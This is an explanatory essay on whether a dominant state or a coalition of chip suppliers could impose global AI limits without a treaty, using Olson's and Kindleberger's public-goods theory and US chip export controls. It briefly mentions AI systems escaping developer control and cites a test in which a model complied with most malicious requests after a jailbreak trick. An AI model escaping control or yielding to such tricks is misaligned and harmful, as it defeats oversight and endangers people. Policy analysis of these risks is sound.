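# Could a dominant state or a coalition of chip suppliers impose global AI limits without a treaty?

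## Why one member of a group may pay for everyone

AI limits are binding ceilings or bans on developing the most dangerous AI systems, such as a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a model. A treaty is the obvious way to make such limits hold worldwide, but it needs the agreement of governments that are competing over the same technology. The United States might be able to impose limits worldwide without one, because it is the most powerful state and home to most of the leading AI companies. So might the handful of states that together control production of advanced AI chips.

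When something benefits everyone in a group, each member has little reason to pay for it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) pointed out that one member may still gain so much that paying the full cost alone is worthwhile. International relations scholars applied this idea to dominant states. They argued, in what is called hegemonic stability theory, that international order and shared goods depend on a hegemon (a state with far more power or resources than any other) to supply or enforce them.

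For AI, the theory suggests that a leading state might bear the cost of global limits itself, force other states to comply, or act with the other states that supply chips. The contrary view is that limits will last only if the leader's rivals, above all China, consent to them. The choice between these views depends a good deal on conditions in the original argument that are easy to overlook.

### Public goods and free riders

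A public good, once somebody supplies it, benefits everyone in a group whether or not they paid, and one member's use of it leaves no less for the others. In the standard example, national defence, an army that keeps invaders out of a city protects tax dodgers as well as taxpayers, and protecting one more resident doesn't reduce the protection of the rest. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, Russell Hardin traces both parts of this definition to the economist Paul Samuelson. Hardin adds that when people can't be excluded, the reason is usually technology and cost rather than logic. For example, a television station that can't easily charge viewers for over-the-air broadcasts can charge them for the same programmes sent by cable.

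Olson used a looser definition, which required only that nobody could feasibly keep the other members of the group from consuming the good. He stressed that a good is public only with respect to a particular group. For example, people in the tall buildings along a parade route can watch for free, while people in the stands have to buy tickets.

Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. David Hume described it in 1739–40, in a passage that both Olson and Hardin quote. He argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he drops out, but that a thousand neighbours cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. In the larger group, one person dropping out hardly changes the result for anyone, including that person.

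Olson argued that members of a large group will fail to act even when they all want a collective good and agree on how to get it. His best evidence is the modern state. Patriotism, a common culture and the usefulness of law and order all encourage citizens to support their government, yet no major state in modern history has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, so all of them tax. No government stands above states to tax them, so one would expect international public goods to be scarce.

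### When one member pays alone

The exception comes from a comparison that each member of the group can make for itself. Let T be the level at which the group obtains the good and C the cost of obtaining it, which rises with T. Let Vg be the value of the good to the whole group, Vi its value to one member, i, and Fi that member's share of the total, Vi/Vg. In Olson's example of property owners lobbying for a tax rebate, Vg is the assessed value of all their property multiplied by the rebate per dollar, and an owner's Vi depends on how much of the property is his.

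If one member pays for everything, its net advantage is Vi − C. It therefore comes out ahead when Vi is greater than C. Dividing both sides by Vg gives the condition in the form that Olson preferred:

**Fi > C/Vg**

A member will pay alone only if its own share of the benefit is worth more than the full cost. The total benefit must therefore be worth more than four times the cost for a member who receives a quarter of it, and more than a hundred times the cost for a member who receives a hundredth.

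Suppose a public good costs 40 units and is worth 60 to a large state, 25 to a middle-sized state and 15 to a small one. The total value is 100, so C/Vg is 0.40. The large state's share of the value is 0.60, which exceeds that ratio, while the other two states' shares are only 0.25 and 0.15.

| | Value of the good | Share of total value | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large state | 60 | 0.60 | 40 | 20 |
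| Middle state | 25 | 0.25 | 0 | 25 |
| Small state | 15 | 0.15 | 0 | 15 |
| All three | 100 | 1.00 | 40 | 60 |

The large state pays alone and nets 20. The other two pay nothing and gain 40 between them, and the middle state's net gain is larger than the large state's. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He kept the quotation marks and disclaimed any moral judgement, since no state has cheated another. The smaller states already have more of the good than they would have bought for themselves, so they have no reason to add to it.

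The large state could try to bargain by threatening to withhold the good unless the others contribute. Olson thought such threats were weak because the member with the biggest share suffers most when the good disappears. In the example above, the large state's position is slightly stronger than that. If it withheld the good, it would lose 60 in benefit but save 40 in cost, for a net loss of 20, while the middle state would lose 25. The middle state therefore has something to fear. But the threat is hard to believe, because everyone can see that if the others refuse to contribute, the large state is still 20 better off paying for the good alone than going without it.

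Even when one member pays, the group usually gets too little of the good. The payer keeps buying more only while its own share of the extra benefit covers the extra cost. Olson writes its stopping point as Fi × (dVg/dT) = dC/dT, where Fi is the payer's share of the group's benefit, and dVg/dT and dC/dT are the rates at which the group's benefit and the total cost rise with the level of the good. The group as a whole would do best to continue until dVg/dT itself equals dC/dT. Suppose the three states could have a stronger version of the good for another 30, and that it would be worth another 40 to them in the same proportions, with 24 going to the large state, 10 to the middle one and 6 to the small one. Together they would gain 10 by buying it. But the large state would be paying 30 for a benefit of 24, so it doesn't buy the stronger version, and the group goes without it. If the good is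 safety, a leader acting in its own interest will tend to buy less than the world would want.

Olson (2008) restated the argument in *collective action*, an economics dictionary entry, but conceded that this picture is too stark. A member that has paid for everything is poorer and becomes more careful with what it has left, while members that have paid nothing are better off and may want more of the good. Both effects shift some of the cost back to the smaller members. He still thought the burden would be lopsided, and cited military alliances and international organisations as examples.

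### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson called a group *privileged* if at least one member gains enough from the good to justify paying its whole cost alone. The three states in the example form a privileged group, so by Olson's reasoning they will presumably get the good, and they need no organisation or agreement to do so.

Olson said "presumption" because a privileged group can still fail to provide the good. If the values in the example were 60, 50 and 45 and the cost stayed at 40, any of the three states would gain by paying alone. But each might wait, expecting another to pay. Olson doubted that they would all keep making this mistake forever. That is reasonable for a good that the group can just as well obtain next year, but less reassuring when delay is itself dangerous.

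In an *intermediate* group, no member gains enough to pay alone, but the group is small enough that members notice whether the others are contributing. If the three states have their original values but the good costs 70, none will buy it alone, because each would gain at most 60 from it. Together they would gain 30 after paying for it, but they may or may not get it. A state might contribute for fear that the others will stop if it stops, or it might hold out for a better deal. Olson thought no general theory could predict the outcome, only that the group would need some coordination, even if just a tacit understanding.

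A *latent* group is so large that one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to any other member. Olson held that members of such a group will not provide the good, however valuable, unless they face "selective incentives", which are rewards only for contributors or penalties only for non-contributors. Examples include taxes backed by fines and union rules that make membership a condition of the job.

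Olson argued that a group is more likely to provide a collective good when its members are unequal, because one of them is then more likely to have a large enough stake to provide it. He suggested that the same logic might explain why large countries carry disproportionate shares of the cost of the United Nations and NATO. The world has nearly two hundred states, which by number alone might make it a latent group, but those states are very unequal. The world may therefore be a privileged group for any particular good that matters enough to one very large state.

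### From groups to dominant states

The economist Charles Kindleberger gave the best-known international version of this idea in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), where he tried to explain why the slump of 1929 became so deep and lasted so long. Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, summarise his answer as the lack of a leader. The world economy needed a country to keep its market open to goods that nobody else would buy, keep lending abroad through the downturn, and supply emergency credit in a panic. Britain had done these jobs until 1913. No country did them when a banking crisis broke out in Vienna in 1931 and spread to Berlin, London and New York, which Kindleberger explained by saying that Britain was unable to and the United States was unwilling.

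That sentence adds a point to Olson's argument: the Vi that counts in practice is the value a government believes the good to have. On Kindleberger's account, the United States had the means to stabilise the world economy and would itself have been better off for doing so, since the collapse hurt everyone's private interests too. By the arithmetic of the previous pages, it should have paid. It did not because, as Eichengreen and DeLong put it, the Americans had not yet realised that stability required them to take on the role.

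Meardon's *On Kindleberger and Hegemony* credits the label to the later literature that Kindleberger inspired, and Robert Keohane used it in a chapter title in 1980. Kindleberger also adopted the economists' vocabulary in a 1986 article, *International Public Good without International Government*. Stephen Krasner argued in 1976 that an open trading system is most likely when one state is dominant and still rising. Robert Gilpin argued that Britain and then the United States built and upheld a liberal world economy because it served their own power and interests.

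Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, explicitly links the theorists of the 1970s to Olson. They treated free trade as a public good and concluded that it would be reliably supplied only if power were distributed among states as interests are in a privileged group. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, sets out a parallel argument for money. Each country is tempted to seek an advantage, for instance by devaluing its currency, and leave the others to keep the system stable. A dominant economy is so large that it suffers much of the damage from instability itself, which gives it a reason to prevent that instability. Writers in this tradition have never agreed on whether such a leader supplies the public good alone, as in the three-state example, or makes the others contribute.

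The theory is also not settled. Eichengreen checked it against the classical gold standard, the interwar arrangements and the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates after 1944. It helped explain some of what he saw, but he found that negotiation and collaboration among states were central even when one country was dominant. He also suspected that a leader's willingness to stabilise the system tends to erode its ability to keep doing so. Gowa was more sympathetic and thought the critics had overstated their case, but she faulted the theory for neglecting the politics of trade between states that have no authority above them. The claim that a hegemon *may* supply a public good has held up better than the claim that only a hegemon can.

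### What the good would be in the case of AI

Global AI limits are meant to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe that crosses borders. An AI system might escape its developer's control or help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and the harm would not stop at the border of the developer's country. Lowering the chance of such an event lowers it for people everywhere. Nobody can exclude a country from that benefit because its government did not help pay for it, and one country's safety does not use up another's, so the lower risk fits the definition of a public good very well. The limits are only the means to that good, and badly drawn limits could cost a great deal and do little to lower the risk.

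For a single state, the value of the good is roughly the amount by which the limits reduce the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss that state would suffer in one. Suppose a government thinks limits would cut the probability from 2 per cent to 1 per cent and puts its own loss at 6,000 in the units of the three-state example. Then Vi is 1 per cent of 6,000, or 60, and the government should be willing to pay 40. A government that believes the reduction is a tenth of that size gets a Vi of 6 and will not pay. Experts disagree about these probabilities by far more than a factor of ten, so whether the group is privileged depends on whose estimate one accepts. In Olson's examples, by contrast, people know roughly what a tax rebate is worth to them.

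The share Fi is also hard to estimate, because it depends on the kind of loss the limits would prevent. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and about a quarter of its economic output. If the loss would mainly be of life, by Olson's rule the United States would have reason to pay alone only if the world's total benefit were more than about 25 times the cost. If the loss would mainly be economic, about four times the cost would be enough. Someone who believes there is a serious risk of human extinction would say that the limits pass either test easily.

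Two of Olson's refinements complicate the case. One, made in a footnote, is that a public good for one group can be a "public bad" for another, as a country's military spending may be for its neighbours. Limits on AI would lower the risk for every state, but they might also freeze the present ranking of AI powers. A government that cares more about catching up than about the risk would see the limits as a net loss, which makes it more an opponent of them than a free rider.

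Olson's other refinement is the distinction between inclusive and exclusive collective goods. Someone who benefits from an inclusive good without contributing takes nothing from the contributors, so they can ignore him, but whatever an outsider gains from an exclusive good, the others lose. Olson's example is a group of firms that hold back output to raise the price of what they sell. A single firm that stays out can expand and capture the gains, so the agreement often fails unless every firm in the industry joins. AI limits have features of both kinds of good. The lower risk is inclusive, but an unrestrained rival can take the markets and military advantages that a state gives up by holding back its own AI industry. A leading state might therefore tolerate a hundred countries that contribute nothing, provided that none of them can build the systems in question, but not a single holdout that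 can.

### Restraint, enforcement and compute

Restraint here means that a state keeps its own AI development within the limits, giving up whatever growth, profit and military strength the forbidden systems would have brought. Enforcement means getting other states to stay within the limits. It requires intelligence and inspection, deprives companies of sales to the other side, and can provoke retaliation.

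A state can limit its own AI developers without restricting foreign ones, and the reverse. If the United States capped only its own laboratories, it would remove only the risk that those laboratories create, and developers elsewhere could continue. If it kept chips from its rivals but let its own companies advance without limits, the limits would not be global, because they would exclude the most advanced developers. In October 2022, for example, the United States placed export controls (national rules that forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a license for it) on advanced chips for China. These controls restricted what Chinese developers could buy but did not limit American developers.

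Worldwide limits would require the large state both to forgo an advantage and to police everybody else, so the C in Olson's condition is the sum of those two costs. Of the 40 in the three-state example, 25 might be the forgone advantage and 15 the cost of policing, and the large state has to be willing to bear both. Olson's model also assumes that a single payer can buy the good, as one rich landowner can hire a lobbyist on behalf of all the others. The condition Fi > C/Vg does not address whether one state's effort is enough to bring about restraint in other states.

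Most proposals for enforcement rely on controlling compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but anyone who has the data and algorithms can copy them almost for free, and no government can recall them. Chips are physical goods that customs officers can count and suppliers can refuse to ship. Developers of the leading models need tens of thousands of them, in buildings whose electricity demand is hard to hide, and very few companies in very few countries can make the best ones.

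A supplier can sell chips to one country and withhold them from another, which makes chips a private good in Olson's terms. Access to compute can therefore serve as a selective incentive to follow the limits. The public good itself, a safer world, provides no such incentive because nobody can withhold it from a country that ignores the limits.

Compute also affects whether states would notice a breach. Olson's distinction between intermediate and latent groups depends on whether members can see what the others are doing, which he defined by the information and institutions a group actually has. A data centre full of chips leaves evidence that a foreign government could find, such as construction work, purchase records and a large electricity bill, while a secret improvement to an algorithm leaves little.

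Finally, a limit on compute can be stated as a number. The amount used in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 20,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations per second and working at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days perform about 6 × 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act already uses this kind of measure, placing extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The number of operations is a proxy for how dangerous a system is. As developers find more efficient methods, the same amount of compute produces a more capable system, so a fixed ceiling allows more capable systems every year.

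## A leader that bears the cost itself

The simplest way for one state to supply AI limits would be to bear the whole burden itself and ask nothing of the other states that benefit. Political scientists call this benevolent hegemony. This approach is attractive because it needs no agreement. If American companies are two years ahead of all others, the US government alone can decide for those two years whether anyone builds the next generation of systems.

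### What Kindleberger expected of a leader

In Kindleberger's account, a leader has to keep its market open, lend abroad steadily and provide emergency credit. Each of these jobs requires it to keep sending money abroad when most governments and investors would rather pull money back.

An open market matters most for "distress goods", which producers must sell at almost any price because their usual buyers have gone. Kindleberger used the term in a 1973 passage reproduced on the blog *IR Folks from Times Past* (2012). His *The 1930s and the 1980s* (1988) describes how, after the crash of October 1929, American banks cut off credit to the brokers who bought imported commodities. The prices of coffee, copper, rubber and other goods fell by 10 to 25 per cent, which badly hurt the countries that exported them. In 1930 the United States raised its tariffs, and more than forty countries retaliated.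 A leader doing its job would have kept buying, at some cost to its own producers.

Steady foreign lending matters because private lenders are unreliable. When the New York stock market boomed in 1928, high interest rates there cut off the loans that Germany, Australia and Argentina depended on.

Emergency credit is for panics, when people rush to turn what they own into cash before others do. A lender of last resort stops the rush by making sure there is enough cash for everyone. Kindleberger noted that such a lender may have to act within hours, and he thought the International Monetary Fund decided too slowly. When Mexico ran into financial trouble in August 1982, the US Federal Reserve lent it $1 billion while the Fund was still trying to arrange new loans from commercial banks. He thought the ideal arrangement for a currency crisis was a network of central banks lending to one another,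 but those with strong currencies had to take the lead.

Kindleberger explains that the leader carries a disproportionate share of the burden because others free ride, but he is less clear about why the leader agrees to this. Webb and Krasner (1989) address that question in *Hegemonic Stability Theory*. They argue that small and medium-sized states are all tempted to wait for someone else to provide stability. Only a hegemon has both the power to provide it by its own actions and the motivation to do so, because its own prosperity depends on the system.

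A model in Eichengreen's paper shows how size produces this motive. Each of two countries can devalue its currency to win output from the other, but any devaluation disrupts the monetary system, and the damage falls on both countries in proportion to their size. Suppose devaluing gains a country 10 and does 30 of damage, and that one country makes up 90 per cent of the world and the other 10 per cent. The small country would bear only 3 of the damage, so it devalues. The large one would bear 27, so it keeps its exchange rate fixed, and it doesn't retaliate because a second devaluation would do it another 27 of damage to win back 10. Benevolence here more or less means behaving well and putting up with bad behaviour from others.

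The model assumes, however, that breaking the rules is worth the same to a large country as to a small one. The leader in AI has the most chips and the strongest companies, so it probably has the most to gain from pressing ahead, as well as a great deal to lose in a catastrophe.

Kindleberger did not think self-interest was enough either. Before the World Economic Conference of 1933, Poland, Belgium, Japan and Britain all proposed recovery plans. He wrote that the United States ignored them as long as they were other people's suggestions for spending American money. He concluded that a sound diagnosis achieves little without the political will to act on it.

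### The same jobs in AI

If the leader slowed its own laboratories, it would be doing the equivalent of keeping its market open, since both mean giving up an advantage while everyone else is seeking one. The United States would hold back its most advanced systems until it had tested them properly.

Funding safety research and testing corresponds to lending against the cycle. Companies have the least time for safety work when competition is closest, which is also when the world needs it most, but a government can keep funding it then. The results are also easy to share. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is as useful to a Chinese developer as to an American one.

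A government may build its own advanced AI partly because it fears being left without any. If it could count on using the leader's systems, it would have less reason to build. Emergency credit can stop a bank run in a similar way, because depositors who fear being last in the queue have less reason to withdraw their money if they trust that the bank can pay everyone.

The comparison understates what an AI leader would lose, because an emergency lender usually gets its money back, while a leader that gives up six months of its lead does not get that time back.

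### Spending a lead on safety

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made the best-known argument of this kind in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He said that if the United States and China are evenly matched, it is rational for both to keep pushing ahead with AI because it has so much economic and military value. He agreed with opponents of American AI safety laws that China would jump ahead if American companies slowed down. His solution was to build a lead, since a country two years ahead might spend six months of that time making its systems safe and still be ahead.

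A country can widen its lead by moving faster or by holding its rival back. Amodei pointed out that moving faster uses up the time the lead was supposed to provide, so he preferred to hold China back with export controls on chips. He was not confident about any of this and said that it "may be futile". He thought the domestic half of the problem was manageable because one law can bind all the American companies, whereas nothing comparable binds the United States and China.

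Anthropic's *2028* (2026) develops the first half of the argument by comparing two futures. In the first, the United States tightens its controls and by 2028 leads by 12 to 24 months, and China does not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic says this lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. In the second, Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind, companies on both sides rush out products without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground.

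Close competition plausibly weakens safety work, but the scenarios illustrate that claim without testing it. The paper recommends closing gaps in the chip controls, stopping Chinese companies from copying American models, and promoting American AI abroad, but it does not recommend a slowdown at American laboratories. In its favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which suggests that the country has not given up much of it to slow down.

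Anthropic also has an interest here, because it competes with the Chinese developers that these policies would hold back and would profit from selling American AI abroad. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but a company's support for getting a lead is weaker evidence than its support for giving up some of one. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes some way towards giving up some of a lead. It proposes that independent testers examine every model above a compute threshold for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that the government have the power to block a model that fails. Complying with such rules would take Anthropic time and money too, and they are a fair sketch of what a leader might do with its six months.

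### Sharing the benefits

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), by a lawyer who had earlier worked at OpenAI, is the fullest proposal for rewarding other states that stay within limits. It is modeled on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered peaceful nuclear technology alongside controls on weapons. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits, and together prevent non-members from having dangerous systems. The United States and its allies would form the core, and the states that gain most from AI would be obliged to contribute to other members, especially those in the Global South.

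O'Keefe sees the sharing partly as compensation. A country that accepts safety rules and restrictions on its AI industry gives something up, and without some redistribution the first countries to develop advanced AI might keep most of the gains. He suggests compensating countries with subsidised use of the leading models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training for local experts and institutions, and cash. He would let the recipients say what they want, because some people in the Global South think earlier programmes of this sort, such as the nuclear ones, delivered less than was promised. Another reason is that China may offer AI on easier terms.

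A recipient might also take the benefits and then leave. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed programme could let a state leave with chips or with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. It is therefore safest for the leader to share things it can withdraw. Discussing Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, Amodei said in the ChinaTalk interview that a supplier can cut off a renter immediately, but someone who owns enough chips can train one model after another.

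Access that the leader can switch off is safe to give, but it does little to reassure a government that worries about depending on the leader. It will probably satisfy countries that mainly want AI for hospitals, schools and business. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a similar recommendation when it urged the US government to support access to useful AI applications to reduce other countries' demand for advanced computing power of their own (CNAS, 2025). China wants an independent industry and has the means to pursue one, so it is much harder to win over this way.

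O'Keefe's scheme is also less benevolent than its name suggests. Benefits go mainly to members, so the AI services are what Olson calls a selective incentive. A member that breaks the rules risks expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and software.

### How much restraint a leader would buy

Olson's reasoning implies that even a leader that willingly pays will usually stop too early. Let T be the number of months for which it holds back its most advanced systems for safety work. Suppose that each further month is worth 100 − 10T to the whole world, so that the early months do the most good, and that each costs the leader 30. If the leader receives 60 per cent of the benefit, it continues until its own gain from another month falls to 30:

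**0.6 × (100 − 10T) = 30, so T = 5**

The world as a whole would do best to continue until the full benefit of another month falls to 30:

**100 − 10T = 30, so T = 7**

Over the two missing months, the world would gain 80 at a cost of 60. The leader would bear the whole cost but receive only 48 of the gain, so continuing would leave it 12 worse off, while everyone else would gain 32. If the others paid the leader between 12 and 32 to continue, both sides would be better off. But that would require negotiating who pays, and the main attraction of leaving it all to the leader was avoiding negotiation.

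With a smaller share, the leader stops sooner:

| Leader's share of the benefit | Months of restraint it chooses |
|---|---|
| 100% (the best outcome for the world) | 7 |
| 60% | 5 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 40% | 2.5 |
| 30% or less | 0 |

In the bottom row, a state that receives a quarter of the benefit, roughly the American share of world output, would not hold back for even one month, because the first month is worth 25 to it and costs 30. It would begin only if the first month were worth more than 120 to the world. These numbers are invented, but they show that a leader can care about the risk, calculate correctly and still do nothing.

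Competition widens the gap between how much restraint the leader chooses and how much would be best for the world. Suppose 10 of the leader's monthly cost of 30 is sales that pass to a foreign rival. Because the rival gains what the leader loses, each month of restraint costs the world only 20. Eight months would then be best for the world, but the leader still stops at five.

### When the lead runs out

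The calculation also assumes that each month of a pause harms the leader equally, which is unlikely if a rival is close behind. A leader that is 24 months ahead can pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead. But in May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American systems were "at least several months" ahead, and called such estimates uncertain. If the lead is actually six months, the same pause would eliminate it. A government that doesn't know how far ahead it is will probably pause for less time than it safely could, or not pause at all.

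Amodei proposes making the lead bigger first, mainly with chip controls. Even if the controls work, the rival still catches up. In his example, it reaches the same level of capability 18 months after the leader has finished its safety work, and it decides how safe to make its own system. A leader's restraint can delay a dangerous system and make the leader's own version safer, but it does not stop others from building a dangerous one.

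The delay would be more useful if rivals used it to adopt the leader's safety methods. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, to copy Anthropic's. However, Anthropic cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Both figures come from American sources and concern an older model, but they suggest that a rival may leave safety methods unused even when it could copy them. Free safety work may even encourage risk. Kindleberger noticed that banks lend less carefully when they expect a rescue, and a developer that expects someone else to solve the safety problems may also see less reason to slow down.

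A delay could also give researchers time to find out how dangerous the systems are. Amodei said that only truly compelling evidence of danger would bring two competing superpowers to pause, and that he did not think such evidence existed in 2025. If six months of careful testing produced it, the leader's restraint might do more to persuade its rival than any offer of benefits. The testing might equally find nothing conclusive, and the leader would still have delayed for six months.

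In 1988 Kindleberger saw American economic leadership faltering with no successor ready to take over. He worried about what would follow, and hoped that the habits of cooperation formed under that leadership would last. The countries best placed to succeed the United States then were West Germany and Japan, which had followed it for most of four decades. In AI, the country closest behind the United States is China, the rival that the American lead was meant to keep at a distance.

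## A leader that makes others comply

A state that limits only its own AI development cannot stop a rival from building what the state has decided not to build. A more forceful leader could make other states accept limits too, or make them pay part of the cost. Political scientists call this coercive hegemony. It needs more power and less goodwill than benevolent hegemony, and the United States has already tried something close to it with AI chips.

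### The leader as tax collector

Robert Gilpin described such a leader in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* (Lanoszka, 2011) summarises him as arguing that a dominant state could supply public goods alone, but is also strong enough to make weaker states contribute, rather as a government collects taxes. It also arranges to get most of the benefits.

For years, writers on hegemony did not clearly distinguish this leader from Kindleberger's. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, argued that they needed to, because the two versions imply different things about who gains.

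In the three-state example, the good costs 40 and is worth 60 to the large state, 25 to the middle one and 15 to the small one. If the large state spends another 5 on enforcement and collects 10 from the middle state and 6 from the small one, its net gain is 60 − 40 − 5 + 16 = 31, compared with 20 when it paid alone. If it instead collects 28 and 17, the other two cover the full cost of 45, and its net gain is 60.

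| Net gain | Large state pays alone | Levies of 10 and 6 | Levies of 28 and 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large state | 20 | 31 | 60 |
| Middle state | 25 | 15 | −3 |
| Small state | 15 | 9 | −2 |
| All three | 60 | 55 | 55 |

The lower levies leave the two smaller states worse off than when they were free riding, but still better off than without the good. The higher levies leave them worse off than if nobody supplied the good.

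The middle state will contribute 28 toward a good worth 25 to it if the punishment for refusing would harm it by more than 28. It will enjoy the good whether or not it contributes, so it contributes to avoid the punishment. How much a leader can collect therefore depends on how badly it can hurt the others, and has little to do with how much the good helps them.

An outside observer would have trouble telling the three columns apart, because in each the good exists, the leader is in charge and nobody rebels. A stable order is therefore not proof that everyone gains from it. This part of Snidal's distinction matters most for AI, because even if every country obeyed an American limit on AI, their obedience would not be evidence that the limit was good for them.

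### What coercion can add

Coercion wastes 5 units in the table because the large state would have supplied the good anyway. But it can also produce goods that no state would otherwise supply. If the good costs 70, the large state won't buy it alone. If it spends 5 on enforcement and collects 15 from the middle state and 9 from the small one, it nets 9, the middle state nets 10, and the small state nets 6. All three are better off than they would be without the good, even though two of them paid under threat. They are in much the same position as citizens who would never pay taxes voluntarily but are glad to have courts and roads.

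This may well be true of AI limits. A leader that receives a modest share of the benefit would buy too little restraint, or none, and levies can make up the shortfall. But the leader decides whether to set them at a level that leaves the others better off.

Gilpin's account also does not make clear why weaker states comply. Lanoszka borrows three possible reasons from the political scientist Ian Hurd: a state may fear punishment, expect to benefit from obeying, or believe the rule is legitimate. Gilpin thought supplying public goods helped a leader make its power acceptable. Lanoszka replies that heavy levies would defeat that purpose, and that if the levies are light enough to leave everyone better off, "coercive" may be the wrong word for them. He also thinks benevolent leaders look more benevolent than they are, because it is hard to tell whether a weak state has really consented to what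 a very strong one wants.

| | Benevolent leader | Coercive leader |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The leader | The followers, in part or in full; the leader pays for enforcement |
| Who gains | Everyone, and free riders may gain most | The leader, and the followers only if their levies are below what the good is worth to them |
| Power needed | Enough wealth to buy the good | The ability to punish any state that refuses |
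| Monitoring | Little, since the others owe nothing | A great deal, since the leader has to know who is complying |
| Why followers obey | They have nothing to obey | Fear, calculation or belief that the rule is legitimate |
| When the leader declines | The good shrinks or disappears unless others take over | Levies become harder to collect; overcharged followers may be glad |

Snidal broke most sharply with the theory on the last row. Using simple formal models, he showed that a leader's decline can leave the group as a whole better off and the gains more fairly divided, whereas hegemonic stability theorists expected it to be bad for everyone. The example can illustrate this, though the numbers are not his. Suppose the large state shrinks relative to the others until the good is worth 38, 37 and 25 to the three of them. The good costs 40, so none will pay for it alone. If they agree to pay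 15, 15 and 10, they net 23, 22 and 15. Nobody loses, and the total is back to 60 because nobody spends anything on enforcement.

That result depends on the three states agreeing. Hegemonic stability theory assumes they can't, and Snidal thought this assumption was probably wrong. If he was right, a few willing states might do the leader's job together, which is the idea behind a coalition of chip suppliers.

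### What a levy means for AI

A coercive AI leader would mostly make other states contribute through their actions rather than with money. They would give up AI systems they would otherwise have built, and let inspectors into their data centres or cut ties with suppliers the leader distrusts.

Gilpin's leader gains from a levy because it receives the proceeds. An AI leader gains when others hold back, even if they pay it nothing, because its companies face less competition and its military faces less of a threat. It therefore has a reason to demand far more restraint than safety requires and to exempt itself. If it does both, other states may end up in the last column of the first table, giving up more for safety than it is worth to them. Whether the leader accepts the same limits is probably the best single test of which column they are in.

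To collect any of this, the leader needs an effective way to punish states it cannot tax, most obviously by withholding chips.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nearly all the most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. A government can ordinarily control only what leaves its own territory, and a chip shipped from Taiwan to China never enters the United States. To restrict such shipments, American officials use the foreign direct product rule, a part of US export law that treats some foreign goods as American because of how they were made.

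If a Chinese company designs an AI chip and asks a Taiwanese factory to produce it, the factory has to answer three questions before it can ship the chips.

1. Is the chip powerful enough to be on the US list of controlled chips?
2. Is it the "direct product" of listed American technology or software? It counts as one if somebody used such technology to design or make it, or if the factory's essential equipment is itself a product of such technology.
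3. Is it going to a country that the rule covers, or to a company with its headquarters in one?

If the answer to all three is yes, the chip is subject to US law, and the factory needs a licence from the US Commerce Department, which can refuse it. The answer to the second question is yes for almost every advanced chip, because engineers everywhere design chips with American software, and every leading factory depends on American machines for some steps.

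The United States can punish a chipmaker in Taiwan even though it cannot send police into the factory. It can prosecute the company's staff if they come within its reach, and it can forbid American firms to supply the machines, spare parts and software without which an advanced factory would soon stop working. In 2020 it used these threats to restrict chip sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC gave up one of its largest customers rather than risk punishment. In October 2022 the United States extended this method to advanced AI chips for China as a whole.

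The rule reaches only companies that depend on American technology, and every use of it gives foreign companies a reason to reduce that dependence. In the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), policy analysts considered what might happen if Washington cut its allies off from AI chips too. In the worst case, Japan and the Netherlands might relax their own restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to China. American officials might then use the rule to control those machines, but the analysts thought using it so broadly would be diplomatically and strategically risky.

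### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, the closest any state has come to setting a worldwide compute limit. Earlier US restrictions on chip sales applied mainly to China and a few dozen other countries. The framework covered every country, dividing them into three tiers.

| | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
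|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 18 allies and chip producers, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No cap |
| Tier 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland | A national cap, with more for approved companies |
| Tier 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Officials would presume that the answer was no |

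The Tier 2 cap was the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country, in total, through 2027. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts the price of that many chips at about $1.25 billion. The cap counted processing power rather than chips, so it would have tightened in practice as chips improved. The same allowance would have covered only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s needed no licence and did not count toward the cap.

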